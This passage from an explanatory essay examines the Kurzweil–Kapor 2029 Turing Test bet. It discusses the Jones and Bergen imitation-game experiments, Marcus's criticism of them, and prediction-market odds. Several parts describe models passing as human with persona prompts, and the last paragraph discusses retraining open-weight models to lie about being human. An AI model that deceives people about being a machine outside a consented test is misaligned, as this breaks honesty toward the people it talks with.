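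I expect the systems tested so far would fail with three experienced judges who had two hours with each candidate. They might well pass with three judges like those on Prolific. The committee's choice of judges could therefore decide the bet if the machine of 2029 is only moderately better than GPT-5.

### Kapor's argument after the experiments

Kapor expected a machine's lack of tacit knowledge to give it away, but in Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least effective a judge could ask. The researchers suggest that the models' training text contains a great deal about such experiences, such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

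Ordinary judges did not recognise the machine, and they did worse when they asked about things it had never experienced. This is the most direct evidence so far against Kapor's argument.

But those judges were not the "smart judge bent on exposing it" whom Kapor had in mind. They asked roughly four questions, and a model can answer a question such as what love feels like with something thousands of writers have already said. Kapor's judge would follow up on details that few people have written about, such as which hand someone uses to hold a phone while unlocking a door with shopping bags on their arm. Nobody has measured how well models do on a long series of such questions.

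French's rating questions, such as how good a name "Flugly" is for a teddy bear, would be a more systematic check, but none of these experiments used them.

The Personal Imitation Game gives Kapor some support. The author's friends knew when he would say "let's gooooo", though probably none of them had ever put it into words, and a system with access to hundreds of thousands of messages got it wrong. The messages presumably contained this information, since they show where in a conversation he used the phrase. But the system retrieved only a small selection of messages for each reply, so the failure may reflect how the researchers built it, and text may still contain enough for a system to learn from.

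The results therefore show that a model can learn enough from text to hide its lack of experience in a short conversation. They don't show that the model has the tacit knowledge. The bet doesn't require that, but it does require the model to keep the gap hidden for two hours, and the results don't show that it could.

### Gullibility or humanlikeness

Gary Marcus thinks the results hardly matter. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he calls the test a test of human gullibility and compares GPT-4.5's success with Goostman's. He writes that fooling many people for a short time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours", and he sees the slangy persona as coaching in tricks. He still prefers his own test, in which a system answers questions about a television show, and was willing to bet that if someone built that test carefully, no system of the time would come close to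 human performance.

His point about trained judges is right and applies directly to the bet. His claim that ChatGPT without a persona "gets beaten by ELIZA" is weaker, because GPT-4o's 21% win rate was not meaningfully different from ELIZA's 23%, and the two never played each other.

Jones and Bergen answer the charge of trickery by arguing that tricks alone can't make a machine seem more human than a real person, as a three-party test requires. Tricks did help in their experiment, where the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model. But ELIZA, which relies entirely on tricks, won fewer than one game in four, so the persona worked only because a capable model was following it.

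They don't claim that a pass proves intelligence. One interpretation they offer is that the test now measures humanlikeness. In 1950, lack of intelligence was the most obvious way a machine would give itself away, so Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Computers are now so good at such tasks that a wrong answer can make a candidate seem more human, and judges pay attention to personality and style instead.

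Jones and Bergen say that the test compares a candidate with the judge's idea of a human being. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people, who don't always behave as judges expect. It also means that results can change as people learn how chatbots write, even if the machines stay the same, so a persona that fools judges in 2025 may give the machine away by 2029.

Marcus disagrees with Jones and Bergen about how impressive the results are, but both positions count against Kurzweil's claim that a machine that passes must have human-level intelligence. Kurzweil could reply that he made the claim only for a valid test, and that a five-minute test with untrained judges is not valid. That reply would be consistent with what he said about Goostman in 2014, but it would also mean that he can't use these results as evidence that he has already won the bet.

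### Sessions, silence and odds

There is no sign that anyone has convened a session of the bet's test, and Long Bets still showed no winner in April 2026. There is also no known public comment by Kapor on the bet since ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear whether language models have changed his mind.

Forecasters disagree about Kurzweil's chances. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, put them at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, so a pass in another team's test would not count. A related market, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, gave a 52% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. The date of that estimate is uncertain, but it is no later than November 2025.

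Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the bet on Metaculus, where 525 forecasters put the probability of a pass at 85% in October 2025. A separate Metaculus question asked when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. The median answer was May 2029, which implies that the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 is only somewhat above even. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless forecasters think the bet's test is easier or the two groups of forecasters differ. All of these odds are at least about a year old, and the play-money markets are small, so they are weak evidence about the bet today.

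Traders have also discussed whether the test will take place at all. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one thinks the bet will most likely end with a concession. Another thinks Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules because no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands. The experiments give a reason to doubt the second view, since GPT-5 posed as a human for fifteen minutes with only a prompt. Meta has also released LLaMa's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so others can retrain it to lie without the company's involvement.
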